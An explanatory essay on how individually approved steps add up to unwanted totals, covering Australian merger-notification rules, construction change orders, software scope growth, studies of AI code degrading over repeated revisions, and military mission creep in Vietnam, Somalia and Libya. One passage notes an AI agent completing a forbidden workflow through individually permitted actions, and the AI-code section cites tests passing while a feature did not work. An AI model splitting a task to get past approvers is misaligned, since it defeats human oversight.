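The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Competition and Consumer (Notification of Acquisitions) Determination 2025* (2025) gives the example of ScanCo, an imaginary pathology and imaging company that starts with revenue of $190 million. ScanCo buys four rivals with revenue of $10 million each without having to notify any of the deals. It must notify the fifth, which is the same size, because the acquired businesses' combined revenue reaches $50 million. It must also notify the sixth, which has revenue of only $4 million. The seventh, with $1.5 million, does not count because the test excludes targets below $2 million. By 2028 the first three purchases are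 more than three years old and have dropped out of the total, but buying a business with revenue of $27 million brings the total to $51 million, so ScanCo must notify again.

The ACCC reviews a deal that reaches the threshold, and may still approve it. The Australian Treasury also made clear that the ACCC may, but need not, consider the combined effect of the past three years' acquisitions when judging the latest deal. Without that power, a review of ScanCo's fifth purchase could become another step test, which would consider that purchase alone.

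A buyer can still stay under the limit by spacing out its purchases. If a company of ScanCo's size bought one rival with revenue of 12 million every year, no three-year period would contain more than four purchases, or 48 million in revenue. After ten years it would have bought rivals with combined revenue of 120 million. The Treasury said the older ban on anti-competitive acquisitions would still cover deals that companies do not have to notify, but the ACCC is not automatically told about them.

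### Honest and planned sequences look the same

An approver sees individual requests but not the plan behind them. A contractor who had wanted a 26.5 million dollar library all along would send the manager the same twenty requests as one who ran into twenty real problems during construction. Examining each request more closely may not help, because a careful slicer chooses pieces that make sense on their own. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent completes a forbidden workflow through individually permitted actions.

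Request sizes that cluster just below a threshold are some evidence of a planned sequence, but honest applicants also trim their projects to avoid an expensive review. Suppose one sequence in ten is planned, and that 80 percent of planned sequences and 20 percent of honest ones cluster below the threshold. Out of 100 sequences, 8 planned ones and 18 honest ones would cluster there. An approver who accused everyone in that group would be wrong 69 percent of the time.

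Better evidence, such as a private memo or a confession, usually comes too late. Rákosi explained his method in 1952, when his rivals could no longer use the information.

Rules should therefore add up the effects of changes rather than depend on proof of intent. A drained bog is equally damaged whether one company planned the drainage or thirty neighbours each dug a ditch. Using the total also lets an approver act early without accusing anyone. The Irish and Australian rules use the total only to trigger a review, whereas a cap would forbid any change that pushed the total over the limit.

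Intent still matters when an authority wants to punish evasion, and it can also matter for closing loopholes in the running total of deals. Australia's total leaves out most deals that a company has already notified for other reasons, so a company might notify a deal early just to keep it out. The Australian Government says a separate anti-avoidance provision is meant to deal with such notifications.

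### Which changes count as related

A rule that adds up changes must specify which ones to count together. The Irish forestry rule of 1996 and the Australian acquisitions rule of 2026 both use a three-year lookback period, but their other criteria for grouping changes differ.

| | Irish forestry rule | Australian acquisitions rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose changes count** | The same applicant's | The buyer's and those of companies connected to it |
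| **What counts** | New forest | Businesses mainly supplying the same or substitutable goods or services |
| **Where** | Adjacent land | Anywhere in Australia |
| **Total that triggers review** | More than 70 hectares | 50 million dollars of revenue, or 10 million for very large buyers |

A narrow definition misses changes that add up to real harm, as the Irish rule did with neighbouring developers. The Australian rule can also be narrow. If a chain of fuel outlets buys a convenience store, the store does not count towards the chain's total, because fuel outlets mainly sell fuel, even if they also sell snacks.

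A broad definition groups unrelated changes together. Australia combines purchases regardless of location, so a clinic bought in Perth counts together with one bought in Brisbane, although few patients would choose between them. The Australian Treasury chose this approach so that the ACCC could consider purchases in different areas together. But it narrowed the rule in another way, by replacing an earlier reference to the same "industry" with one to substitutable goods or services.

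Counting projects together can also be unfair to whoever comes last. If Ireland had counted all recent planting on a bog, regardless of who did it, a farmer who wanted to plant 5 hectares after the neighbours had planted 68 would have needed an assessment that none of them needed. Ireland raised a similar concern about peat, arguing that the cost of assessing very small plots would end the traditional practice of cutting turf for home use.

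Australia limits the burden by not counting targets with revenue below 2 million dollars or assets the buyer no longer holds. The exemption for small targets spares many harmless deals, but it also gives a buyer who splits up acquisitions a new threshold to stay under. A chain could buy fifty shops with revenue of 1.9 million dollars each, or 95 million in all, and none of it would count towards the total.

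## Scope creep and change orders in software and construction

A project's scope is the work included in its contract or plan. A change request proposes altering that work, and a change order is the signed document that alters it and, if necessary, the price and completion date. On large projects, a change control board may decide which requests go ahead. Software teams often skip the paperwork. A customer asks for a feature and someone agrees to it without moving the deadline. This is the usual form of scope creep. A change order can add money and time to cover the extra work, but projects that price every change properly can still drift.

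### One change order, from request to signature

Suppose the council's staff ask for a larger children's room halfway through building the library. The architect draws the new walls and sends the contractor a change request. The contractor estimates 600 hours of labour at 60 dollars an hour, 40,000 dollars of materials and 4,000 dollars of equipment hire, for a total of 80,000 dollars. It adds 15 percent for overhead and profit, then asks for 92,000 dollars and five more days. The architect checks the quantities, the project manager checks the price against the 6 percent rule, and both sides sign. The contract price rises from 10 million to 10,092,000 dollars, and the completion date moves back five days.

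That price covers only the children's room. But the electricians who were about to wire that floor now have to work elsewhere and come back, and the site supervisor spends days on new drawings instead of supervising the crews. New Horizons Foundation's *Quantifying the Cumulative Impact of Change Orders for Sheet Metal Contractors* describes a "ripple effect" of diluted supervision, work done out of sequence, rework and rushed schedules. The Construction Industry Institute's *Construction Changes and Change Orders* (1991) adds that workers lose momentum whenever a change interrupts them, and that crowded work areas slow everyone down.

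Even the changed work can take more labour than a normal estimate allows. The Construction Industry Institute's *The Effects of Change on Labor Productivity* (1994) reports that labour efficiency on changes averaged about 70 percent of normal. At that rate, the 600 hours in the estimate would become 857. The main causes were missing materials or information and out-of-sequence work, so a change that avoids these problems may need few extra hours.

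The number of orders matters too, because changes interfere with one another. Suppose every pair of change orders on the library requires 20 hours of extra coordination and rework. Then n orders add 20 × n(n − 1)/2 hours, so one order adds nothing, five add 200 hours and twenty add 3,800. Real orders interact less uniformly, and many never interact at all. But anyone who prices each order as if it were the only one will leave out all the extra work from interactions, however careful the estimate.

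A contractor could try to include a share of the cumulative impact of changes in the price of each change order. According to *Timing and Severity of Cumulative Impact of Changes on Labor Productivity* (2022), this is hard to do accurately, since individual orders normally cover only their direct effects and nobody knows in advance how many more will follow. Signing a change order can also settle all claims arising from that change, so a contractor who doesn't reserve the right to claim for later disruption may lose it.

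### Field data on cumulative impact

Much of the early evidence comes from C. A. Leonard's 1988 master's thesis at Concordia University. Leonard examined 90 cases from 57 projects, using the files of Revay and Associates, a consultancy that works on construction claims. He found that productivity losses rose with the hours spent on change orders as a share of the original contract hours, and that losses were worse when the project had other serious problems. *Change Orders Impact on Labor Productivity*, a later paper that models the timing of changes, also used Revay's data.

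Projects in a claims consultant's files are not typical. They are there because someone lost enough money to pay for an expert, so a project that absorbed many changes without trouble would rarely appear. The National Academies' *Resolving Construction Disputes* (2024) cites a study of 780 Colorado highway projects in which only 62, or 8 percent, had claims. As an illustration, if productivity losses across all projects followed a bell curve with an average of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the worst 8 percent ended in disputes, the disputed projects would have an average loss of about 29 percent. A contractor who used that figure for an ordinary job would overstate the likely loss nearly threefold.

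The Colorado study also found that delays caused more claims than added items and change orders did. Some of the loss in disputed projects may therefore be due to late drawings or bad weather.

Broader samples support the general direction of Leonard's result. Ibbs (2005), in *Impact of Change’s Timing on Labor Productivity*, analysed 162 projects of many sizes and types and described them as representative of the industry. Change was associated with lower productivity, and late change did more damage than early change. Hanna, Russell and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of Change Orders on Labor Efficiency for Mechanical Construction*, likewise found that change orders reduce efficiency more the later they come. This makes sense, because moving a wall on a drawing takes less work than moving one that already has pipes in it.

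None of these studies assigned changes at random, and a badly designed building will produce both late change orders and slow work even if the orders themselves do no harm. Hanna also developed one equation to determine whether cumulative changes had affected a project and another to estimate by how much, and saw them as a basis for negotiation between owners and contractors. They are useful for that, but they can't show what a particular project would have cost without its changes.

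A more direct method is the "measured mile", which compares productivity in an undisturbed stretch of the job with productivity in a disrupted one. If a crew needs 50 hours to install 100 metres of pipe in the undisturbed stretch and 65 hours in the disrupted one, the loss is 15 hours per 100 metres. A project with hundreds of changes may not have an undisturbed stretch to measure. *Case Law and Variations in Cumulative Impact Productivity Claims* applied this and other court-accepted methods to a single case and got considerably different estimates of the loss. So the existence of cumulative impact is much better established than its size on any one project.

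### How fast software requirements grow

Software engineers often measure scope in function points, a count of what a program does for its users. They can work out a monthly growth rate by comparing the count when the requirements were agreed with the count at delivery. The most widely quoted figure, from the software metrics specialist Capers Jones, is about 2 percent a month. It is a rough guide because it comes largely from Jones's client companies.

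A project that starts with 1,000 function points and grows 2 percent a month has 1,000 × 1.02²⁴, or about 1,608, after two years. At 1 percent it has about 1,270. At 2 percent, the monthly additions grow slowly, from 20 points in the first month to about 32 in the twenty-fourth, and none would look unreasonable to someone approving it.

The effect on the schedule is larger. A team that completes 50 function points a month would finish the original 1,000 in 20 months. If the requirements grew by 1 percent a month, it would finish in the twenty-sixth month. If they grew by a flat 20 points a month, it would take about 33 months. But if they kept compounding at 2 percent a month, the team would never finish unless someone froze the requirements or hired more programmers. It would come closest in the fourth year and then fall further behind.

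Software projects can succeed even when their requirements grow quickly. Kulk and Verhoef (2008), in *Quantifying Requirements Volatility Effects*, studied 84 low-risk projects at a bank and insurance group, totalling about 16,500 function points. Practitioners had treated growth of 5 percent a month as a warning of failure, yet more than a fifth of the successful projects exceeded it. Kulk and Verhoef concluded that the tolerable rate depends on a project's size and duration. Growth of 5 percent a month adds about 16 percent to a three-month project but would more than triple a two-year one.

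### When changes amount to a different contract

US federal construction contracts normally let the government order changes within the general scope of the work. The contractor must carry them out and receives an adjustment in price and time. Under the cardinal change doctrine, the government breaches the contract if its changes make the work materially different from what the contractor agreed to do, and the contractor can claim damages.

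In *Wunderlich Contracting Co. v. United States* (1965), the Court of Claims held that there is no exact formula for deciding when a series of changes goes too far. Judges should weigh the size and nature of the changes and "their cumulative effect upon the project as a whole". The contractor had built a veterans' hospital through a long series of changes, and it lost because the court found that the finished hospital was essentially the one in the contract.

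The contract in *Saddler v. United States* (1961) was for a levee that needed about 5,500 cubic yards of earth. The government then revised the work so that it took more than twice as much, and the contractor won the case. Because there was only one revision, the case is more useful for judging how much the work must change for a contractor to win than for judging how small changes add up.

In both cases the court compared the finished work with the original baseline, which nobody has to do when signing a change order. But the comparison came after the work was over and focused mostly on what the contractor had built. A hospital can match its first drawings even after hundreds of disruptive changes. Its contractor may have lost a great deal of money and still have no cardinal change claim, and an ordinary claim for lost productivity often fails for lack of hard data, as New Horizons Foundation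 notes. Some procurement laws avoid the need for judgment by capping modifications at a share of the contract price.

### Were the estimates too low from the start?

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) concluded that overruns occurred instead because promoters had made projects look cheap to get them approved. They compared the cost of 258 transport projects with the estimates used when deciding to build. Nine out of ten projects cost more than estimated, and costs were 28 percent higher on average. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years, whereas honest errors should fall on both sides of the actual cost and shrink with experience.

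If this is right, small approvals often reveal an overrun without causing it. The library may have been going to cost 26.5 million dollars from the start. The council would still have approved a project it would have rejected if presented all at once, but the mistake would have been in the first vote, and better control of the later requests would not have produced the building for 10 million.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* that an estimate made at the decision to build describes an early version of the project, and that much of the later increase pays for changes in scope. Scope creep raises costs nearly every time, so the one-sided errors could come from either underestimation or scope creep. Flyvbjerg replies that planners know scope tends to grow and should allow for it. That is a fair criticism of an estimate, but it counts any predictable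 scope growth as underestimation, so the two explanations overlap.

Analysts can separate the effect of a low estimate from the effect of later changes by pricing the original design again, using what the builders have since learned about ground conditions, wages and materials. If the library as first drawn would have cost 22 million dollars, the low estimate accounts for 12 million of the 16.5 million overrun, and the changes for the other 4.5 million. Bids also help because they arrive before any change orders. If every serious bidder asks for far more than the estimate, the estimate was probably too low.

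A log of change orders helps only if it records the reason for each one. On a library project, an order for a bigger children's room adds scope, while an order for deeper foundations because nobody tested the soil pays for something the building always needed. A bidder who notices such an omission can also bid low and make up the money on the change order, when no competitor can undercut the price.

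Lost productivity makes it harder to separate bad estimates from the effects of later changes. When changes slow down the electricians' original work, the extra hours appear under that work and look like a bad estimate. A study that subtracts only the price of change orders from the overrun will therefore give too much weight to Flyvbjerg's explanation, while one that counts every change order as scope growth will give it too little. Flyvbjerg's data are strong evidence that estimates at approval are too low to rely on. They don't show how much of the gap later decisions could have prevented, and people who have already spent heavily on a project may be reluctant to stop whether the overrun came from a low estimate or from later changes.

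### Code that AI changes repeatedly

When an AI system revises code many times, each version becomes the starting point for the next. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) began with ten samples of C and Java code that had passed security reviews. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revised each sample ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human edits in between. The revised code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first round and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

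The first three rounds differed clearly from the last three, but neighbouring rounds did not differ significantly. With so few samples, small differences between neighbours would be hard to detect statistically, and a reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would also struggle to notice them. In one sequence of requests for faster code, the model removed a bounds check in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory management, with several errors that let the program use memory it had already released.

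Prompts that asked for security led to fewer distinct vulnerabilities than prompts that requested new features (38 versus 158), but only 27 percent of the security rounds made the code safer on balance. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which followed 96 chains of GPT-4o revisions, reports a degradation rate of 28.6 percent even when the model was explicitly told to strengthen security.

Evidence from real projects is more mixed. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters wrote code much faster for about two months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and both increases lasted. Much of the increase came from having more code. In a model that accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant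 effect on warnings, and complexity was about 9 percent higher.

Neither study shows that each AI change passes its tests while the code gets steadily worse. Shukla and colleagues recorded whether the code still worked but did not report the results, and He and colleagues did not measure test results. The clearest example is an anecdote in *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026), in which 38 unit tests passed although the feature they covered did not work at all.

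In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured both test results and code quality. They gave 15 AI models 36 programming problems whose requirements grew over three to eight stages, with each model extending its own earlier code. Complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77 percent of the sequences, and redundant code grew in 75.5 percent. Models told to write clean code produced better first versions, but their code then deteriorated at the same rate. However, the tests usually detected a problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the stages.

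Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that failed tests matter more than untidy code. They took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects and had AI agents attempt each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own code. When all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points.

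In 68 percent of cases, the agent's own code was already failing earlier tests when the next task began. Agents almost never repaired it, and only 1.9 percent of those attempts ended with every test passing. But when the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. This is good evidence that AI-written code is not inherently a bad foundation for the next AI change, at least over three steps. The human changes in these sequences typically altered only 17 lines, so the study does not rule out a slower decline over hundreds of larger changes, or code that people find harder to read.

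One practical remedy for drift in software may be to keep every earlier test and run all of them after each change. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a long project that did something similar. Over 1,019 work sessions, AI agents built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Partway through, the compiler handled 61 of 100 test programs correctly. Repairs raised that to 93, and all 93 still passed when the researchers reran the same 100 programs after a later revision.

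## Mission creep and escalation in military interventions

People use "mission creep" for three things. An intervention's aims can widen, as when soldiers sent to guard food convoys start hunting a warlord. The aim can stay the same while a government commits more troops and money to it. Or planners may have underestimated the job from the start, so the force only grows towards the size it always needed.

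Hot Air's *Mission leap* (2014) quotes a narrow definition of mission creep that covers changes to the mission itself, not to its timeline or intensity. According to The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*, Adam Siegel drew a similar distinction in 1998. He used "task accretion" for taking on tasks that turn out to be necessary for the original objective, and "mission shift" for taking on tasks that lead beyond it. Increasing the means for the same objective can still be cumulative drift if the approvers would have refused the total commitment. If planners misjudged what the job required, the mistake was in the first approval, as with a construction estimate that was too low.

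### Vietnam, from advisers to ground combat

The Geneva Accords of 1954 divided Vietnam into a Communist North and a US-backed South. By the early 1960s the South's government was losing ground to Communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, whom the North supplied and later reinforced with its own army. According to political scientist Richard Betts's *Misadventure Revisited* (1983), the United States increased its military advisers from 948 in November 1961 to 2,646 two months later to prevent a collapse. By 1964 there were 23,000.

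Five decisions in 1965 turned the U.S. advisory effort in Vietnam into a ground war. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, cover them in *Marine Combat Units Go to DaNang, March 1965* and *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*.

| Date in 1965 | Decision | American troops | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Send two Marine battalions to the air base at Da Nang | 3,500 Marines, on top of the advisers | Guard the base, which supported the bombing of North Vietnam |
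| 1–2 April | Send two more battalions and up to 20,000 support troops, and let the Marines fight | 33,000 in Vietnam by 20 April | Try out American troops against the guerrillas |
| 20 April | Put 17 American and allied battalions in five coastal enclaves | 82,000 planned | Deny the Viet Cong victory until the North negotiated |
| June | Let the American commander, General William Westmoreland, use troops anywhere in the South | No new total | Support the South Vietnamese army where it was failing |
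| July | Raise the force to 44 American and allied battalions | About 175,000 planned | Prevent a collapse, then defeat the enemy |

Officials had spent a year debating the bombing of North Vietnam, but they hardly discussed the Da Nang landing, which broke a long-standing rule against fighting a land war in Asia. When the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, set out a strategy for President Lyndon Johnson on 7 February, he did not mention ground troops. Almost everyone in Washington saw the Marines as a one-time answer to a problem at one base, though Westmoreland's staff in Saigon considered them the start of a build-up.

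Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, warned on 22 February 1965 that South Vietnam's government would "seek to unload other ground force tasks upon us" and that more requests for troops would follow. He added that no force could prevent surprise mortar attacks. He still supported sending one battalion to Da Nang, because Westmoreland was so worried about the base there. The Marines thought they were too few to secure it, and on 1 July the Viet Cong broke in and did considerable damage. Some of the later troop increases at Da Nang therefore corrected an early misjudgment of how many troops the base needed.

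The April decision changed the troops' mission. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 328* (1965) approved "more active use" of the Marines and told officials to avoid publicity. Johnson wanted people to see the changes "as being gradual and wholly consistent with existing policy". This partly resembles salami-slicing, because it hid a deliberate change from people who might have objected.

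By July 1965 the officials involved knew they were crossing a threshold. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara (1965) gave the president three choices: withdraw, hold at about 75,000 troops, or expand. His memo of 20 July recommended expanding. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* quotes his warning that perhaps 100,000 more troops might be necessary in early 1966.

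The choice may have been less open than the memo implies. The Pentagon Papers' *Part IV C 6 a* lists a message of 17 July telling McNamara that Johnson had already approved the plan's 34 American battalions. On 28 July Johnson announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 men. In the speech, reproduced in History on the Net's *Why We Are in Vietnam* (1965), he said the commander would need more later and would get them. The United States had 184,000 troops in Vietnam by the end of the year and eventually more than 500,000.

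The official aim hardly changed during this build-up. A policy statement of March 1964 called for "an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam", and Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought it could have dated from 1954. But American leaders also wanted to stay out of a major war in Asia. As Betts points out, the two goals did not clash badly until 1965, when the South seemed about to fall without American troops. Johnson then gave up on avoiding a major war so that he could keep pursuing an independent, non-Communist South.

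### Did leaders think each step would be the last?

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, argued in 1967 that the United States had stumbled into a quagmire in Vietnam. *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) reprints a passage in which he wrote that officials had "reasonably regarded" each step as the last they would need. He called the result "a triumph of the politics of inadvertence", a land war that no president had wanted or intended.

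Washington's view of the Da Nang landing fits this pattern well, but the July decision does not, since McNamara and Johnson both said at the time that more troops would probably follow. Kennedy's decision of November 1961 does not fit either. His advisers had told him to expect little improvement unless he accepted all of Taylor's proposals and made an unequivocal commitment, but he accepted only some of the proposals.

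Ellsberg built his reply on cases like that one. In his view, presidents escalated in a crisis even though they had been warned that the step would not be enough. Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, set out a "stalemate machine" with three rules:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam before the next election.
2. Avoid a list of ten drastic measures, running from bombing South Vietnam or Laos through combat troops to nuclear weapons, unless the first rule requires them.
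3. Keep the risk of losing in the next six months very low, and break the second rule only as far as that takes.

A crisis would push a president to use the mildest forbidden measure that would hold off defeat. The North would match the effort, the fighting would settle at a higher level, and another crisis would then require a stronger measure. Ellsberg also explained why so many official reports were optimistic. Once an escalation began, reports from the field improved, officials came to believe them, and the administration adopted more ambitious goals until the next setback.

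This model's weakness is that Ellsberg inferred its rules from the decisions they are supposed to explain. He also allowed presidents to take neighbouring measures on the list in either order, which makes the model easier to fit to what happened. Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon Papers project, replied in 1971 that Ellsberg went well beyond the evidence in describing stark pessimism and foreknowledge of disaster. He also thought Ellsberg gave too much weight to elections. Presidents believed that losing Vietnam would damage American prestige and lead to a larger war elsewhere, and most Americans agreed.

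Gelb and Betts argue that the system worked in the sense that it achieved the leaders' aim of not losing. South Vietnam did not fall until Congress cut its aid in 1974 and 1975. Until the summer of 1965, presidents did the minimum they thought necessary to prevent defeat. After that, Johnson did as much as he thought politics and diplomacy allowed.

Gelb and Betts's best evidence is the advice that presidents turned down. The Joint Chiefs of Staff promised success in the air war only if Johnson let them bomb every target within eight weeks, but he released the targets gradually over four years. Leaders who expected each step to win the war would have had more reason to take the steps that came with a promise of victory. Gelb and Betts acknowledge hopeful periods, such as 1962 and late 1967, but find that pessimism soon returned.

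Only Schlesinger's account of the escalation in Vietnam fully describes cumulative drift, because in it leaders approved each step without ever considering the total commitment. Ellsberg argues that they knowingly played for time and accepted a stalemate as the result. Gelb and Betts argue that they approved the main goal as a whole and kept approving it. The documents support Schlesinger on the Marine deployment to Da Nang, but they support his critics on the larger decision, the troop increase of July 1965.

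It is harder to judge whether leaders foresaw the scale of the war, because the July plan had no upper limit and the number of troops needed depended on how far the North was willing to go. Gelb and Betts concede that leaders accepted "the costs each administration could foresee for itself", and that very few people foresaw the situation of 1968. Kennedy, who was reluctant to send any combat troops, might well have refused to send half a million.

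It is less clear that Johnson would have refused. Betts thinks withdrawal in early 1965 would have been only a possibility, even if Johnson and his advisers had known for certain that gradual pressure would fail and that the gloomiest military estimates were right. In late 1965 McNamara privately estimated that the war might need 600,000 troops by 1967, with no guarantee of success, and the build-up continued. The growing commitment from Kennedy's military advisers to Johnson's ground war may therefore have been cumulative drift, but from late 1965 it looks more like a gamble taken by decision-makers who knew its approximate size.

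### Somalia and Libya

The aim of the intervention in Somalia widened within months. In December 1992, during a famine, UN Security Council Resolution 794 authorized an American-led force to make the country safe enough for aid deliveries. President George H. W. Bush called this a "limited objective", according to *Mission Creep* (2025). In March 1993, Resolution 814 gave the incoming UN force a much bigger job, which included disarming militias and helping to rebuild Somalia's political institutions.

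On 5 June militiamen killed two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers. The next day Resolution 837 authorized the arrest of those responsible, and American troops were soon pursuing the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid. Eighteen American soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu that October. The American force had shrunk from about 25,000 to fewer than 5,000 while the mission's aims were growing.

The Security Council gave a new authorization each time the aim changed. Resolution 814 was a form of rebaselining, since it openly replaced a narrow mandate with a broad one. The Council added the manhunt in a single day, when few members would have wanted to reopen the whole mission. By contrast, the U.S. Senate and House passed different versions of a resolution on the deployment and never reconciled them.

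Somalia is a fairly good example of drift from Washington's side. Bush had promised a short relief operation, and his successor, Bill Clinton, announced a withdrawal within a week of the Battle of Mogadishu. But the mission grew in only a few steps, one of them large and public.

The resolution authorizing the intervention in Libya stayed the same throughout. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which allowed "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it and five abstained, including Russia and China. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO kept bombing until rebels captured and killed him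 in October.

Hot Air lists Libya among interventions whose real scope officials denied, and describes it as the use of airpower for regime change. The intervening leaders argued that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi ruled, so defeating him served the original aim of protecting them. That argument has some force, but it could turn almost any mandate to protect civilians into a mandate to overthrow a government. The leaders never asked the Security Council to approve regime change, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

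Libya is therefore a weak example of cumulative drift by the Security Council. Its members approved one broad text, and others decided how broadly to interpret it. NATO approved its own operation in 90-day periods and extended it twice, but those votes concerned only its duration.

### Time limits, renewal votes and exit criteria

Presidents Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson each made political reform a precondition for more aid to Vietnam, but Gelb and Betts found that each ignored his own condition. The threat to withhold aid was not credible because doing so might have brought down the government they were trying to reform.

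The enclave plan was also supposed to begin with a test. Johnson meant to try four Marine battalions in two enclaves to see whether American troops could fight this kind of war. Within three weeks, officials had agreed on 17 battalions in five enclaves without waiting for a trial, so the test could not stop the expansion.

The political scientist Richard Neustadt criticized Johnson's staff for never seriously studying how to get out. Betts considered whether governments should set a cut-off point before they intervene. He warned that if the press learned of such a study, the commitment would lose support at home and credibility abroad. An enemy who knows the cut-off date can also wait for it. But Betts thought the early phase of a commitment was the crucial one, because presidents stake their reputations then, when the long-term consequences are least certain. A limit is therefore most useful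 early, when leaders also have the strongest reasons not to announce one.

Congress tried to impose a general limit in 1973 with the War Powers Resolution. It requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days, or 90 if troops need time to leave safely, unless Congress authorizes them. When the 60 days ran out in Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not count as "hostilities", because American forces were playing a supporting role and faced little danger. In June 2011 the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the operation, then 238 to 180 against a bill to restrict its funding, and the operation continued.

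Renewal votes avoid that problem because the mission ends if nobody acts, but legislatures and councils usually renew. The Security Council sent a peacekeeping force to southern Lebanon in 1978 for six months and kept extending the mission until August 2025, when it set a final end date of 31 December 2026. Germany's parliament renewed its Afghanistan mandate every time it came up from 2001 until the withdrawal in 2021, and by 2010 had raised the troop ceiling from 1,200 to 5,350.

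Each vote in a long run of renewals might have been justified at the time, so the number of renewals does not prove that the votes were a formality. The German votes also forced ministers to defend the mission in public and to ask for each increase. But a member who asks only whether leaving this year would be worse than staying another year is judging just the next extension, and can reach the same answer every year for twenty years.

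Congress has had more success with funding cutoff dates. It forced Nixon to end the bombing of Cambodia in August 1973, and after the Battle of Mogadishu it cut off funds for most American military operations in Somalia from 31 March 1994. American combat forces left a few days before the deadline. In both cases Congress acted only after the intervention had become unpopular, and in Somalia Clinton had already promised to leave by that date.

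## Why acceptable steps need not make an acceptable whole

The library's project manager could defend the final cost by saying that each rise made sense at the time. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each change is acceptable, given the state just before it.
2. Acceptability carries over from step to step. If B is acceptable given A, and C is acceptable given B, then C is acceptable given A.
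3. Therefore the final state is acceptable, given the first one.

The argument is valid, because with twenty changes, applying the carry-over premise nineteen times leads to the conclusion. So if the result is unacceptable, at least one premise must be false. Acceptability often doesn't carry over, so the result can be unacceptable even when every approval was sound. People looking for a mistake usually search the record for a step that somebody should have refused, and sometimes they find one.

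Some relations carry over from one step to the next. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, Ann is taller than Carla. Being within 6 percent of a price does not carry over, since two rises of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent. The same problem might arise even if approvers used good judgement at each step instead of the library's crude rule.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a hypothetical man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he can try out any settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays at that setting or moves up one in exchange for 10,000 dollars. He can never move back down.

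Every week he has the same good reason to move up, since he gets 10,000 dollars and can't feel any extra pain. If he always does, then after 1,000 weeks (a little over 19 years) he has 10 million dollars and is in so much pain that he would give all the money back to return to 0. The weekly trials let him find out in advance how the high settings feel, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. Quinn thought most people were in a similar predicament, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

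Governments can face the same problem. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* describes an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. She would always rather give the order to one person fewer, but she would also rather give it to everyone than to no one. If she started with an order covering everyone and granted exemptions one at a time until it covered no one, she would approve of each exemption but end up with a policy she likes less than the original.

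#### Is there a hidden stopping point?

One reply is that the self-torturer must have made a mistake at some particular step. Let V(n) be the total value to him of living at setting n, counting both the money and the pain. Then:

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

If he is worse off at 1,000 than at 0, the left side is negative, so at least one of the weekly changes on the right must be negative too. He should have refused that step. On this view, the carry-over premise still holds, but the premise that every step was acceptable is false.

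Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy defended a version of this reply in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). They imagined the man trying the settings many times in different orders and describing how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one up 4 percent of the time. He can't feel the difference when he compares the two directly, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more. Since an extra 10,000 dollars also means less to him as he gets richer, he should eventually find a step that isn't worth taking.

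Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) raise several objections in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. In one, a man named Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will worsen the pain by an amount he can't notice. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept, whatever that setting is. But if the self-torturer's hidden stopping point were at that setting, Barry would have to refuse.

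Their other main objection concerns risk. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, say 1 in 100,000. One cigarette is then almost harmless, but someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years has about a 95 percent chance of getting cancer. Each choice is just like the one before, so no cigarette can be the first that isn't worth its risk. Standard decision theory therefore allows a smoker with stable preferences only to smoke always or never, but Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is plainly reasonable to smoke a few and quit.

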